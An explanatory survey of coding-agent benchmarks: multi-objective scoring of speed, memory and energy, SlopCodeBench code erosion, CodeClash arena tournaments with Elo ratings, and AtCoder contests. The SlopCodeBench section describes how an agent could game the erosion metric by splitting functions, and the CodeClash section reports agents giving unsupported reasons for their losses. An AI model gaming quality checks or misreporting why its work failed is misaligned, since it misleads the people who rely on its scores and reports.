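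Another option is a weighted sum, which turns both quantities into one number. If *w* is the weight on running time and lower scores are better:

score = *w* × (new time / old time) + (1 − *w*) × (new memory / old memory)

With equal weights, B scores 0.75, C 1.33 and A 1.63. Patch A beats B only if time gets more than 89% of the weight. That threshold depends on how the designer expresses speed. If the score is instead *w* × speedup minus (1 − *w*) × the memory ratio, with higher scores better, A beats B when speed gets a little over 50% of the weight. A designer who gives speed 70% of the weight would therefore prefer B under the first formula and A under the second.

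A cloud provider might charge for memory multiplied by time, which gives some users a natural way to combine the two. The original would then be billed for 480 gigabyte-seconds per run, patch A for 360, B for 240 and C for 640. Patch C is 1.5 times faster than the original but would cost a third more to run.

The Pareto set requires no weights. It contains every option that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Patch B is faster than C and uses less memory, so C is excluded whatever the user's priorities. B also beats the original, which leaves A and B. The choice between them depends on how much the user values speed relative to memory.

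A Pareto set is a shortlist, so a leaderboard needs a further rule to pick a single winner. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a comparison of models, agent designs and prompts, finds the Pareto set for accuracy, energy and delay on each task and type of hardware, then picks one set-up from each set using a score that balances the three. Optimising each quantity separately is a poor substitute for considering them together. Wang, Li and Ding (2025) point out in *LLM4Perf* that methods for tuning software settings to a single metric have to start again for every new metric and miss how the metrics interact.

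### How often studies measure more than speed

Böhm, Weigell and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Optimizing Energy Efficiency in ICT*, reviewed 21 studies of language models that write or transform code to use fewer resources, and counted how many studies used each kind of metric.

| Metric | Studies |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 12 |
| Running time | 10 |
| Energy | 5 |
| Memory | 5 |
| Number of arithmetic operations | 2 |
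| Latency (delay) | 1 |
| Code quality | 1 |

Researchers measure running time much more often than other properties, but six of the ten studies that measured it also measured memory or energy. The main gap is in measuring code quality. The review is about energy, so it probably includes more energy studies than a general survey would, and it covers nothing published after 2025.

EffiBench records memory use, but its main metric is running time, so using twice the memory doesn't worsen a program's result on that metric. One study in the review instead combines running time, memory, energy and arithmetic operations in a composite metric called Green Capacity, which also takes correctness into account. *SWE-Opt* notes that GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, which are built from real repositories, do not measure memory.

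### Memory

SWE-Opt has 102 tasks from three Python data libraries. It measures running time and two kinds of memory use, and reports all three separately. Peak memory is the most the program uses at any moment, which determines whether the program fits on a given machine. Time-weighted memory is the average over the whole run. Both exclude memory already in use at the start.

Average memory use can mislead when a patch changes the running time. Suppose a program uses 100 megabytes for nine seconds and then 1,000 megabytes for one second. Its peak is 1,000 megabytes and its average is 190. If a patch shortens the first stage to one second, the average rises to 550 megabytes, almost three times as high, even though the peak is unchanged and the program finishes sooner.

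Experts' patches improved running time on 93.1% of the 102 SWE-Opt tasks and peak memory on 70.6%, so they must have improved both on at least 65 tasks. Speed and memory therefore often improve together, for example when a patch stops a program from copying data unnecessarily. In one task from the xarray library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the largest workloads about 100 times faster and cut peak memory by a factor of about 16.

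That result was unusual. When three models worked as agents with up to 50 steps per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 measurably changed peak memory on 2.0% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash on none. They did better on running time, which they measurably changed on 14.7% to 17.6% of the tasks. All three measurements come from the same patch, so the test doesn't show what the models could do if memory were their only goal. Much stronger models have appeared since.

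### Energy

The energy a program uses is its average power multiplied by its running time. If a program becomes faster because it does less work, it normally uses less energy too. If it becomes faster by using more processor cores at once, its power rises, so the energy saving is smaller than the speedup.

*SysLLMatic* (2025) uses language models to optimise whole applications, and measures latency, memory, processor cycles, throughput and energy. In BioJava, a library for analysing biological sequences, the model spread a loop over all the available cores. The program ran 3.62 times faster and used 2.15 times less energy, so its average power rose by a factor of about 1.7. It also used more than twice as many processor cycles. The change clearly helps someone waiting on one job, but on a busy server, where other jobs need those cycles, it could reduce the total work done. Böhm and colleagues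 recommend reporting the changes in speed, power and energy separately, so that readers can see where a saving comes from.

In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) compared the energy use of code optimised by models with that of EffiBench's human solutions. They tested 11 open models under four settings each and gave them repeated feedback on time and memory. In 38 of the 44 combinations, the models' code used 6% to 638% more energy than the human solutions. Earlier models' programs ran much slower than these human solutions, so the newer models' code may have used more energy because it was slower too. The result therefore does not show that making code faster raises its energy use.

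The optimisation itself also uses energy. The number of runs needed to recover it is:

break-even runs = energy spent on optimising / energy saved per run

For the six combinations that beat the human solutions, the median break-even point was about 210,000 runs per problem. A service that calls the function ten times a second would reach that in about six hours, while a job that runs once a day would need more than 500 years. The break-even point also depends on the starting code. Emami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a very wasteful program's energy use fell from 318 joules per run to 2.6, saving the energy spent optimising it within 100 runs.

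### Asking for one quality and changing another

Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, tested what happens to the other qualities of code when a model tries to improve one. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-Reasoner fix bugs from a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and kept the 17 tasks that all three models solved. Each model then rewrote its own patches four times, once each to improve maintainability, security, running time and memory use. The researchers ran each project's tests on the rewritten patches and recorded the time and peak memory.

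The table shows GPT-4o's results on two tasks from Django, a library for building websites.

| Request | Task 13933: time, memory | Task 11039: time, memory |
|---|---|---|
| None (first patch) | 5.64 s, 20.57 MB | 38.81 s, 42.87 MB |
| Improve maintainability | 3.65 s, 18.81 MB | 13.98 s, 21.34 MB |
| Improve running time | 3.65 s, 177.27 MB | 14.06 s, 222.50 MB |
| Improve memory use | 3.41 s, 18.84 MB | 14.07 s, 21.35 MB |

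GPT-4o appears to have traded memory for speed. It solved ten tasks when asked to improve running time, and on all ten the tests ran faster but used more memory than with its first patch. Sun and colleagues treat this as a trade-off.

Another possible explanation is that test conditions affected the results. Asking for maintainability or lower memory use made the tests about as fast as asking for speed did, so something may have slowed the machine when the researchers timed the first patches. Much of the extra memory may also come from how the tests ran. GPT-4o solved seven tasks under both the running-time and the memory request, and on six of them the difference in memory was between 147 and 163 megabytes. Unrelated bug fixes are unlikely to need almost the same amount of extra memory.

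There is better evidence that a request can fail to achieve its own aim. CodeQL, a program that checks source code for known faults, was used to count problems before and after Claude Sonnet 4 tried to make code more maintainable. The count fell on only one task, stayed the same on 13 and rose on two, in one case from 3 to 44. Unlike running times, these counts do not depend on the state of the machine.

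Correctness also fell. When GPT-4o rewrote its patches to improve running time, they fixed the bug on ten of the 17 tasks, compared with eight for memory use and two for security. Some of this drop would probably have happened whatever the request, because the researchers had chosen tasks the models had already solved and then allowed only one new attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better, fixing the bug on 16 of the 17 tasks when asked to improve running time.

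### Code that degrades over successive changes

Maintainability matters most when someone has to change the code again, which a benchmark that scores a single patch cannot test. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build programs in stages, called checkpoints. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total, and at each one the agent receives new requirements and has to extend its own earlier code. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more languages at the second checkpoint and three more at the fifth. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone then has to rewrite much of it.

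The benchmark tests correctness at every checkpoint and measures two kinds of untidiness:

- Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code.
- Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions.

To calculate erosion, the researchers count the independent paths through each function, a number that rises with every branch, such as an "if". They multiply this count by the square root of the function's length in lines, then add up the results for all functions. Erosion is the share of this total that comes from functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines contributes 20 × 10, or 200. Five functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each contribute 20, for a total of 100. If the program contains only these six functions, its erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

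Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Across all checkpoints, the agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 public Python projects. Erosion rose in only 53% of those human-written projects, and by less at each step. Agents' code also becomes messy over the rounds of CodeClash's tournaments.

Orlanski and colleagues then told agents which bad habits to avoid. The table compares the results with those from a prompt that asked only for a solution. A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and for earlier ones.

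| Model and prompt | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, solve only | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, write clean code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.4, solve only | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, write clean code | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, solve only | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, write clean code | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |

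The code became much tidier in every case. GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer checkpoints, while GPT-5.3 Codex solved as many as before. The "solve only" rows show each model's best run with that prompt, so they may exaggerate the loss. In general, the new prompt gave agents a cleaner start but did not slow the decline from one checkpoint to the next.

In SlopCodeBench, models add features and are not scored on speed, but optimisation can cause the same kind of damage. A fast path adds a branch to a function and often repeats some of its logic. In the SysLLMatic tests, the prompts asked for better performance and did not mention maintainability. The average number of paths per function changed by −1% to +21%, depending on the application.

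Snorkel AI's public *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard lists erosion and verbosity for every entry but ranks entries by the share of checkpoints whose own tests they pass. GPT-5.6 Sol is first with 63 of the 196 checkpoints, and GPT-6 Astra is second with 62. Giving even a small weight to erosion and verbosity would reverse their order, because Astra's code has less than half the verbosity (0.16 against 0.38) and lower erosion (0.56 against 0.66).

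More reasoning can also make code tidier. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion falls from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at very high effort, but the cost per checkpoint rises from $0.99 to $4.17 and the model passes slightly fewer checkpoints. The top ten entries all have higher erosion than the average human project.

### The case for one objective

A single objective makes results easier to compare. A speedup of 2× means the same thing in any benchmark, even if the tasks differ in difficulty. Böhm and colleagues found that studies variously report memory use as the peak, the total over time or a ratio to another program. They conclude that inconsistent reporting limits comparison more than a lack of metrics does.

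Running time is also easy to measure, despite the problems with noise, because every machine has a clock. Measuring energy requires access to the processor's power readings and a way to separate one program's use from that of everything else on the machine.

The best argument for speed as a measure is that it is hard to dispute, whereas measures of code quality depend on rules that reasonable programmers could reject. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4o's first patches added 425 maintainability problems, compared with 30 for the human patches. But 386 of the 425 came from a single task, and the most common problem by far was circular imports between files. On the other 16 tasks, GPT-4o added 39 problems and DeepSeek-Reasoner added 30.

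Such measures are also easy to exploit once they affect a score. Under SlopCodeBench's definition, a function with 12 paths counts towards erosion, but two functions with six paths each do not. An agent could lower its erosion to zero by splitting every function that counts into smaller ones, whether or not the result is easier to read. Orlanski and colleagues report erosion and verbosity separately because code can get worse on one but not the other. A single maintainability score would hide that difference.

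These are good reasons to rank entries by speed, but not to ignore everything else. A designer could still rank by speed alone and set a limit on memory. SWE-fficiency sets a loose one by running every program with a fixed 16 gigabytes. A tighter limit, such as 1.5 times the original program's peak, would reject patches that gain speed by using much more memory. Maintainability is harder to limit this way because there is less agreement on how to measure it.

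## CodeClash: codebases that compete

CodeClash, by Yang and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton, scores a program on whether it beats another program, whereas benchmarks that add a memory limit or a maintainability test still run each program alone. In CodeClash, each model works as an agent on its own codebase, and the codebases then compete in a code arena, which determines the winner. The models never play the games themselves. Speed can help a program win, for example by letting it look further ahead before each move, but it is not scored separately.

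### One tournament, step by step

Both agents start from the same codebase. It holds the game's documentation, the software that runs the arena and a simple program that already works, so even an agent that changes nothing can compete. The prompt describes the game in a few sentences and leaves the agent to find out the rest. Each round has four steps:

1. The agents edit their codebases separately, for up to 30 turns each. On every turn, an agent sends one command to a terminal and sees the output.
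2. The arena software checks that both programs are valid entries, for instance that they compile. If only one is valid, its agent wins the round. If neither is, the round is a tie.
3. The arena runs the programs against each other, usually 1,000 times, because most of the games involve chance. It also shuffles the order of the players, so that neither gains from its position. The better overall result, such as more games or more money won, takes the round.
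4. The software copies the logs of these games into both codebases, and the next round begins.

The agent that wins more of the 15 rounds wins the tournament. If the two agents tie, the one that won a round most recently wins.

An agent remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what it wrote into its codebase. If it discovers in round 3 that its program keeps running into walls, it has to fix the fault or leave a note before round 4. It also cannot see its opponent's code, so it has to work out the opponent's strategy from the logs.

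### Core War and poker

The main experiment used six arenas.

| Arena | What the programs do |
|---|---|
| BattleSnake | Steer snakes around a grid and try to outlast each other |
| Core War | Try to destroy each other inside a shared memory |
| Halite | Capture territory on a grid |
| Poker | Play no-limit Texas hold'em |
| RoboCode | Drive tanks in a gun battle |
| RobotRumble | Command teams of robots on a grid |

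Core War takes place in a simulated memory, a ring of cells that each hold one instruction. The simulator loads the two programs, called warriors, at random positions, and they take turns executing one instruction each. A process stops if it reaches an invalid instruction, so a warrior attacks by writing invalid instructions, known as bombs, into cells that its opponent is about to execute.

One simple warrior, called Dwarf, fills four cells, three with instructions and one with a bomb. The first instruction adds 4 to a stored address, the second copies the bomb to that address, and the third jumps back to the first. Dwarf therefore bombs every fourth cell. In a memory of 8,000 cells, it drops 2,000 bombs and executes 6,000 instructions to go all the way round. Because 8,000 is a multiple of four, the bombs land on Dwarf's own bomb cell but never on its three instructions.

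Dwarf will eventually hit any opponent that fills four neighbouring cells and stays where it is. A warrior can survive by copying itself around the memory, since it loses only when all its processes have died. Another kind of warrior scans the memory for its opponent and attacks where it finds it. The best design depends on the opponent, so a change that helps against one can hurt against another. The logs are of little help, because they usually record only who won, how long the game lasted and how many processes survived.

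In poker, each program gets two private cards and shares five face-up cards with its opponent. In every betting round it chooses from a list of legal actions, such as folding, calling or raising by any amount up to all its chips. It wins the pot by holding the better hand or by making its opponent fold, and the program with more chips at the end wins.

The poker logs are much more detailed. They record every bet and both players' private cards, so an agent can see how its opponent bets with a weak hand. Suppose the opponent folds to a large raise four times out of five. If a program raises 10 chips with a worthless hand to win a pot of 10, it gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 chips on average. The same bluff loses 10 chips every time against an opponent that never folds.

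A program could instead aim for a balanced strategy that no opponent can exploit. Researchers have solved or nearly solved some two-player forms of poker. Yang and colleagues defend poker as a test because games with three or more players are far from solved, but their poker tournaments had only two players.

### The ratings

CodeClash tested eight models from 2025. Each of the 28 possible pairs played ten tournaments in each of the six arenas, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. A tournament took 75 minutes on average, so the experiment amounts to about 2,100 hours of play and editing.

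Yang and colleagues summarise the results as Elo ratings, numbers fitted to wins and losses whose differences predict the chance of winning. For models A and B with ratings *R*(A) and *R*(B):

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A))/400))

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an overall rating of 1389, which is 264 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1125. Sonnet's predicted chance of beating Gemini in a tournament is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−264/400)), or about 82%. The predicted chance is 50% for equal ratings and 91% for a lead of 400 points.

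CodeClash chooses the set of ratings that makes the whole record of results most probable, so the order of the tournaments has no effect. Chess organisations, by contrast, usually update ratings after each game. Only differences between ratings matter, and CodeClash fixes the average at 1200.

| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker | BattleSnake | Halite | RobotRumble | RoboCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
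| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 | 1470 | 1408 | 1423 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 | 1339 | 1522 | 1293 | 1409 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 | 1357 | 1576 | 1309 | 1338 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 | 1253 | 1111 | 1361 | 1033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 | 1369 | 1185 | 1092 | 1217 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 | 1115 | 1186 | 1044 | 1315 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1004 | 1170 | 886 | 833 | 824 | 1016 | 1033 |
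| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 | 860 | 784 | 1057 | 890 |

The overall ratings have uncertainties of 16 to 20 points, so Sonnet 4.5's lead of 29 over GPT-5 is not secure. To test the ranking, the researchers repeatedly resampled or simulated the results and fitted new ratings. The same model came first in 84% to 90% of these trials. Pairs of models kept their order 98% of the time, in large part because most pairs have ratings that are far apart.

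The ratings also imply that Sonnet 4.5 won about 75% of its tournaments, but the paper gives its average win rate as 69.9%. This kind of fit should reproduce each model's total wins, so the two figures may come from slightly different sets of tournaments.

The models' ratings vary between arenas by much more than the gaps at the top of the overall ranking. By the formula, Sonnet 4.5 should beat GPT-5 in 93% of Core War tournaments but only 12% of poker tournaments. Sonnet's overall lead depends on Core War, since GPT-5 has the higher average rating over the other five arenas (1432 to Sonnet's 1382). GPT-5 mini comes second in BattleSnake and poker but last in Core War. Ratings within a single arena have uncertainties of 41 to 73 points, so smaller differences, such as those among the top three in RoboCode, may be due to chance.

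CodeClash has since added more arenas. Its documentation lists one in which programs negotiate in a simulated supply chain to earn the highest average profit, and another in which they defend a simulated network of drones against cyberattacks. The drone arena appears from its description to compare how well each program defends the network, so a rival may affect who wins without affecting a program's own score.

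Yang and colleagues also ran 20 Core War tournaments with six models competing at once. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in two-player games. Tournament winners took 28.6% of the points on average, not far above the 16.7% that an equal split would give. The ranking stayed the same as in two-player games, except that GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast 1, whose two-player Core War ratings were already close, changed places.

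### What agents do between rounds

Nearly all the logs and tools an agent needs are in its codebase, and Yang and colleagues wanted to know how well agents use them. They gave GPT-5 the record of an agent's turns in a round and had it answer three questions:

- Could anything in the logs, tests or analyses that the agent looked at have motivated its changes?
- Did the agent state a reason for a loss that it had no evidence for?
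- Did the agent test its changes, either in trial games or with unit tests?

For the first and third questions, the team removed the agent's written reasoning from the record so that a persuasive explanation could not influence the judge. The table shows some of the answers beside the ratings.

| Model | Overall rating | Rounds with ungrounded changes | Rounds with tested changes | Files created per tournament |
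|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | under half | 56% | over 30 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | over 65% | 50% | 21 |
| o3 | 1343 | almost 80% | about 20% | under 5 |

Many agents read only the first lines of a log or calculated their win rate in the last round, neither of which shows what went wrong. The testing figures overstate how often agents tested their changes, because the judge was told to count a round without significant changes as tested.

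These apparent weaknesses don't predict the ranking well. o3 did badly on both grounding and testing, but it is close behind GPT-5 overall and has the highest rating in Halite. It may have chosen good changes from general knowledge of the games, without needing the logs. CodeClash also found no correlation between win rates and how many files or lines an agent edits, but with only eight models, it could have missed a weak or moderate one.

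Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a loss in more than 17% of rounds, and in 46% of rounds in BattleSnake. Typically, an agent read the opening lines of one game's log and then explained how the game had ended. Longer explanations contain more claims for the judge to check, so this measure may favour terse models such as o3.

Three of the paper's authors checked the judge by answering the same questions for 100 rounds. GPT-5 agreed with their majority on 91% of rounds for grounding, 88% for unsupported reasons and 94% for testing. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. That is good agreement, although the annotators were not independent of the study and GPT-5 was judging its own rounds as well as other models'.

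When GPT-5 and the people disagreed about unsupported reasons, GPT-5 was slightly more likely to report one. A judge that reports too many cases makes the rate too high, so the rates seem, if anything, to be overestimates, although Yang and colleagues conclude that they are conservative.

Agents rarely recovered after losing. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. o3 won 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet's chance of winning the next round was below 15%, and every other model's was below 10%. CodeClash takes this as a sign that models cannot reconsider a failing strategy.

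Part of the fall would occur even if agents adapted well, because a loss is more likely against a strong opponent. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds against weak opponents and 45% against strong ones, and meets each kind equally often. It wins 70% of all rounds. But a loss is 11 times as likely to have come against a strong opponent as against a weak one, so the model wins about 49% of the rounds that follow a loss. A fairer test would compare the rounds after a loss with other rounds against the same opponent.

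The codebases also fill up with clutter. By the end of one BattleSnake tournament, Sonnet 4.5 had created 52 files. Of these, 13 had names beginning with "analyze_", and most of those did the same job on a different log. On average, it created 18 files per tournament that were never used after the round in which it made them. The number of files in these codebases rose almost in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas in human projects it usually levels off once the structure is in place.

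For an agent with no memory and a limit of 30 turns, writing a new script may be quicker than finding and understanding an old one. The arena doesn't penalise an untidy codebase, and the model that made the most files won the most. Fifteen rounds may be too few for the clutter to do much harm.

Agents had little trouble using the terminal. More than 85% of their commands ran successfully, and after a failed command the next one worked more than 80% of the time. The weaknesses CodeClash reports are therefore mainly in choosing and checking a strategy.

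### Showing agents their opponent's code

In a separate experiment, GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the code their opponent used in the previous round. Each pair played ten tournaments.

| Model | Rounds won | Change from the usual rules | Rounds in which it read the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
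| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

Models that read the code more often did not win more, and GPT-5, which read it least often, gained the most. But each model played only 20 tournaments, and rounds within a tournament tend to have similar results, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

This experiment used Core War according to the paper's main text, but Halite according to its appendix. The results are consistent with Halite, where GPT-5 has a higher rating than Sonnet 4.5. In Core War, Sonnet is so far ahead that GPT-5 is very unlikely to have won the most rounds.

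### Results against human programs

RobotRumble has a public leaderboard of programs written by people. Yang and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play ten tournaments against gigachad, the best open-source program on the leaderboard at the end of October 2025. Sonnet had the highest rating of the eight models in this arena, and it could revise its program before every round while gigachad stayed the same. Sonnet lost all 150 rounds and did not win any of the 37,500 games in them (250 per round).

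The paper's abstract says "top models lose every round against expert human programmers". The evidence is one model, Sonnet, playing against one program at one game. The result is still remarkable, because even a much weaker program might win an occasional game out of 37,500. It doesn't show how Sonnet would do against average human programs.

The researchers later built a human ladder, a ranked set of human-written programs for a model's program to compete against. They collected 58 programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, ran every pair against each other and ranked them by Elo rating. A model starts with the weakest human program as its codebase and plays seven rounds against each opponent in turn. According to the appendix, it moves up if it wins at least three of the seven, including the last. Its score is the rank of the highest opponent it beats across five attempts. Because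 the human programs never change, testing a model on a ladder is more like comparing its code with a reference patch than entering it in a tournament.

The paper is unclear about whether rank 1 is the weakest or the strongest program. The appendix ranks programs from weakest to strongest and treats a higher number as a better result. On that reading, each rank in the table is also the number of human programs the model beat. The last two columns give the number beaten if rank 1 is instead the strongest program.

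| Model | Core War rank, of 264 | RobotRumble rank, of 58 | Beaten in Core War if 1 is strongest | Beaten in RobotRumble if 1 is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 43 | 60 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 233 | 54 | 32 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 260 | 57 | 5 | 2 |

If the appendix defines rank correctly, GPT-5 mini beat all but four of the 264 human Core War programs, although it has the lowest Core War rating of the eight models. Sonnet 4.5, which has by far the highest rating, beat 55 fewer. But the paper also says that the ladder broadly agrees with the main ranking, which is true only if rank 1 is the strongest program. In that case, Sonnet beat 60 of the human programs and GPT-5 mini beat five. This reading seems more likely, but it contradicts the appendix. Until the researchers clarify which definition they used, the ladder cannot show whether these models were close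 to the best human programmers or far below them.

The ladder provides some evidence about how much the harness matters. Yang and colleagues normally use mini-SWE-agent, a harness that offers only terminal commands, because special tools might suit some models better than others. They repeated the climb with SWE-agent, which adds a file editor and code search. Across three models and two games, no score changed by more than two ranks. Harnesses made a larger difference in several optimisation benchmarks, where the codebases are much bigger and harder to search.

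All these results are for 2025 models, and newer ones have since topped human ladders in other contests.

### Training a weaker model to compete

Few newer results exist for CodeClash itself. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether a weak model could learn a strong model's habits. Qwen3 Coder 30B is an open model from the same family as the lowest-rated entrant in the original experiment. In BattleSnake, it often broke its own program, for example by overwriting the main file and losing the lines that start the game server.

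Training the model on records of other agents' play did not work reliably. Zhang therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the reasoning in its own BattleSnake records, leaving the commands unchanged. Each step now began with what the agent had just observed, then gave the purpose of the next step and the action it would take. Zhang trained the final model on up to 430 of these records, split into six-turn segments, and entered it in one tournament against each of three opponents.

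| Opponent | Rounds won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 30B before training | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The table leaves out rounds in which all 1,000 games ended the same way, since this usually meant that a program was broken. CodeClash counts such a round as a loss for the broken program if its opponent's works, so the table measures the quality of working programs and partly ignores reliability. Both sides produced broken programs in the first tournament, but most of those in the second came from Qwen3 Coder Plus.

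The size of the improvement is uncertain because there was only one tournament per opponent, and its cause is also unclear. Earlier versions, trained on about 150 records, beat the untrained model 6–2 with stretches of four turns but lost 1–12 with stretches of either two or eight. The final version used both a new length and almost three times as many records, so the study does not separate the two effects.

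Zhang also tried giving more weight to records in which an agent checked its code before submitting it. This led to fewer broken programs during practice, but checking that a program runs does not help an agent decide what to change, and the resulting model lost 3–6 to the untrained one.

Training on rewritten records did change how the model spent its turns. The table shows the share of commands used for four kinds of checking.

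| Activity | Before training | After training | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the results of earlier rounds | 1.2% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Reading the logs of individual games | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Running scripts that analyse many games | 0% | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| Testing its own program | 4.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% |

Comparing Qwen before and after training gives better evidence that attention to feedback helps than comparing o3 with its rivals does. However, the training may also have taught Qwen some of Sonnet's BattleSnake tactics. The trained model checked the score far more often but still never opened any individual game's log, where it could have seen how its snake died.

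## Other contests between programs

CodeClash is one of several contests in which models write competing programs, and these contests differ in how much one entrant can affect another's result. In some, the programs run separately and the organisers compare their scores. In others, a program plays fixed human-written opponents or opponents that keep improving. Agents can also compete by setting tasks for one another.

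### Contests in which programs never meet

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, holds 10 to 18 heuristic contests a year. Each sets an optimisation problem that nobody can solve exactly in the time available. In one contest, the program receives many delivery requests, selects a required number of them and plans a route that visits each pick-up point before the matching drop-off point. It has two seconds per input, and shorter routes score better.

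A code-optimisation benchmark usually requires a particular output and scores the running time, whereas these contests limit the running time and score the quality of the output. Speed still helps, because a faster program can compare more routes in two seconds.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 40 past contests. A model can test and revise its program before submitting it. The benchmark then scores the program on hidden inputs, finds where that score would have ranked in the original contest, and converts the rank into an Elo-like performance figure, usually between 0 and 3500. The human results are fixed, so a model's figure doesn't depend on how other models do.

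AtCoder also gives its contestants an overall rating, but a single excellent contest can raise it a lot. In the 2025 tests without long refinement, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 1456, above the human average of 1414, even though its average performance was 1044, below the human average of 1260. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models by average performance.

Agents that refine their programs over many attempts do much better. ALE-Agent, which Sakana AI built for these contests, reached an average performance of 1879 and ranked in the top 6.8% of contestants. *KAPSO* (2026) reports 1909 and the top 6.1% for its own agent, but notes that the small number of contests makes such results noisy.

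In *ALE-Bench*, as in the optimisation benchmarks, a strong result on one task may not carry over to others. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an agent that beat the winning human program on a problem about drawing a polygon within certain constraints. ALE-Agent had also done unusually well on that problem, but less well on similar ones. Other developers have used the same problem to test their systems, so results on it are weak evidence of how agents would do on a new one.

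### AI systems against people in live contests

New problems are a better test because no solutions exist when the contest starts. In the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, a system from OpenAI beat the human finalists in a two-day contest on a single problem. The organisers had chosen a problem designed to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Przemysław Dębiak, the 2025 champion, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), new inputs decided the final ranking, so entrants could not win by tuning their programs to the inputs used for the provisional ranking.

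OpenAI's system also won the separate algorithm division, where answers must be exactly right. It solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. An OpenAI researcher said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation, and had no internet access.

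A person had won the ten-hour heuristic final a year earlier, in 2025, when Dębiak finished about 9.5% ahead of OpenAI's model, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* ALE-Agent also improved quickly in ordinary contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that it came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. That December, it beat all 804 human entrants in a four-hour contest.

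The December problem was to plan production over 500 steps, using machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. ALE-Agent's program first built a plan by repeatedly taking the option that looked best at the time. It assigned value to machines that were not yet running, which helped it to invest early. It then improved the plan by simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. The program could make small changes or rebuild large parts of the plan at once. It also used many of the constant-factor optimisations from earlier sections, such as precomputed tables.

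ALE-Agent's win took 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and cost about $1,300. But Sakana AI calculated that the agent's record across all its contests would place it 66th among active users.

People may still have an advantage in longer contests. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured how fast agents improve as they use more tokens. For comparison, they considered a system that solves a problem many times from scratch and keeps its best answer. Suppose one such system makes *n* attempts and another makes *m*. Each of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first system wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). Setting this equal to the Elo formula gives:

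Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*)

Ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task, and an agent that learns from its earlier work should gain more. The researchers gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, including some from AtCoder. Several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase at first. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that on average across the problems, so starting afresh would have gained more than continuing. On a shape-packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens between three sessions scored 264 points higher than using them in one long session, and 355 higher than splitting them between ten short ones.

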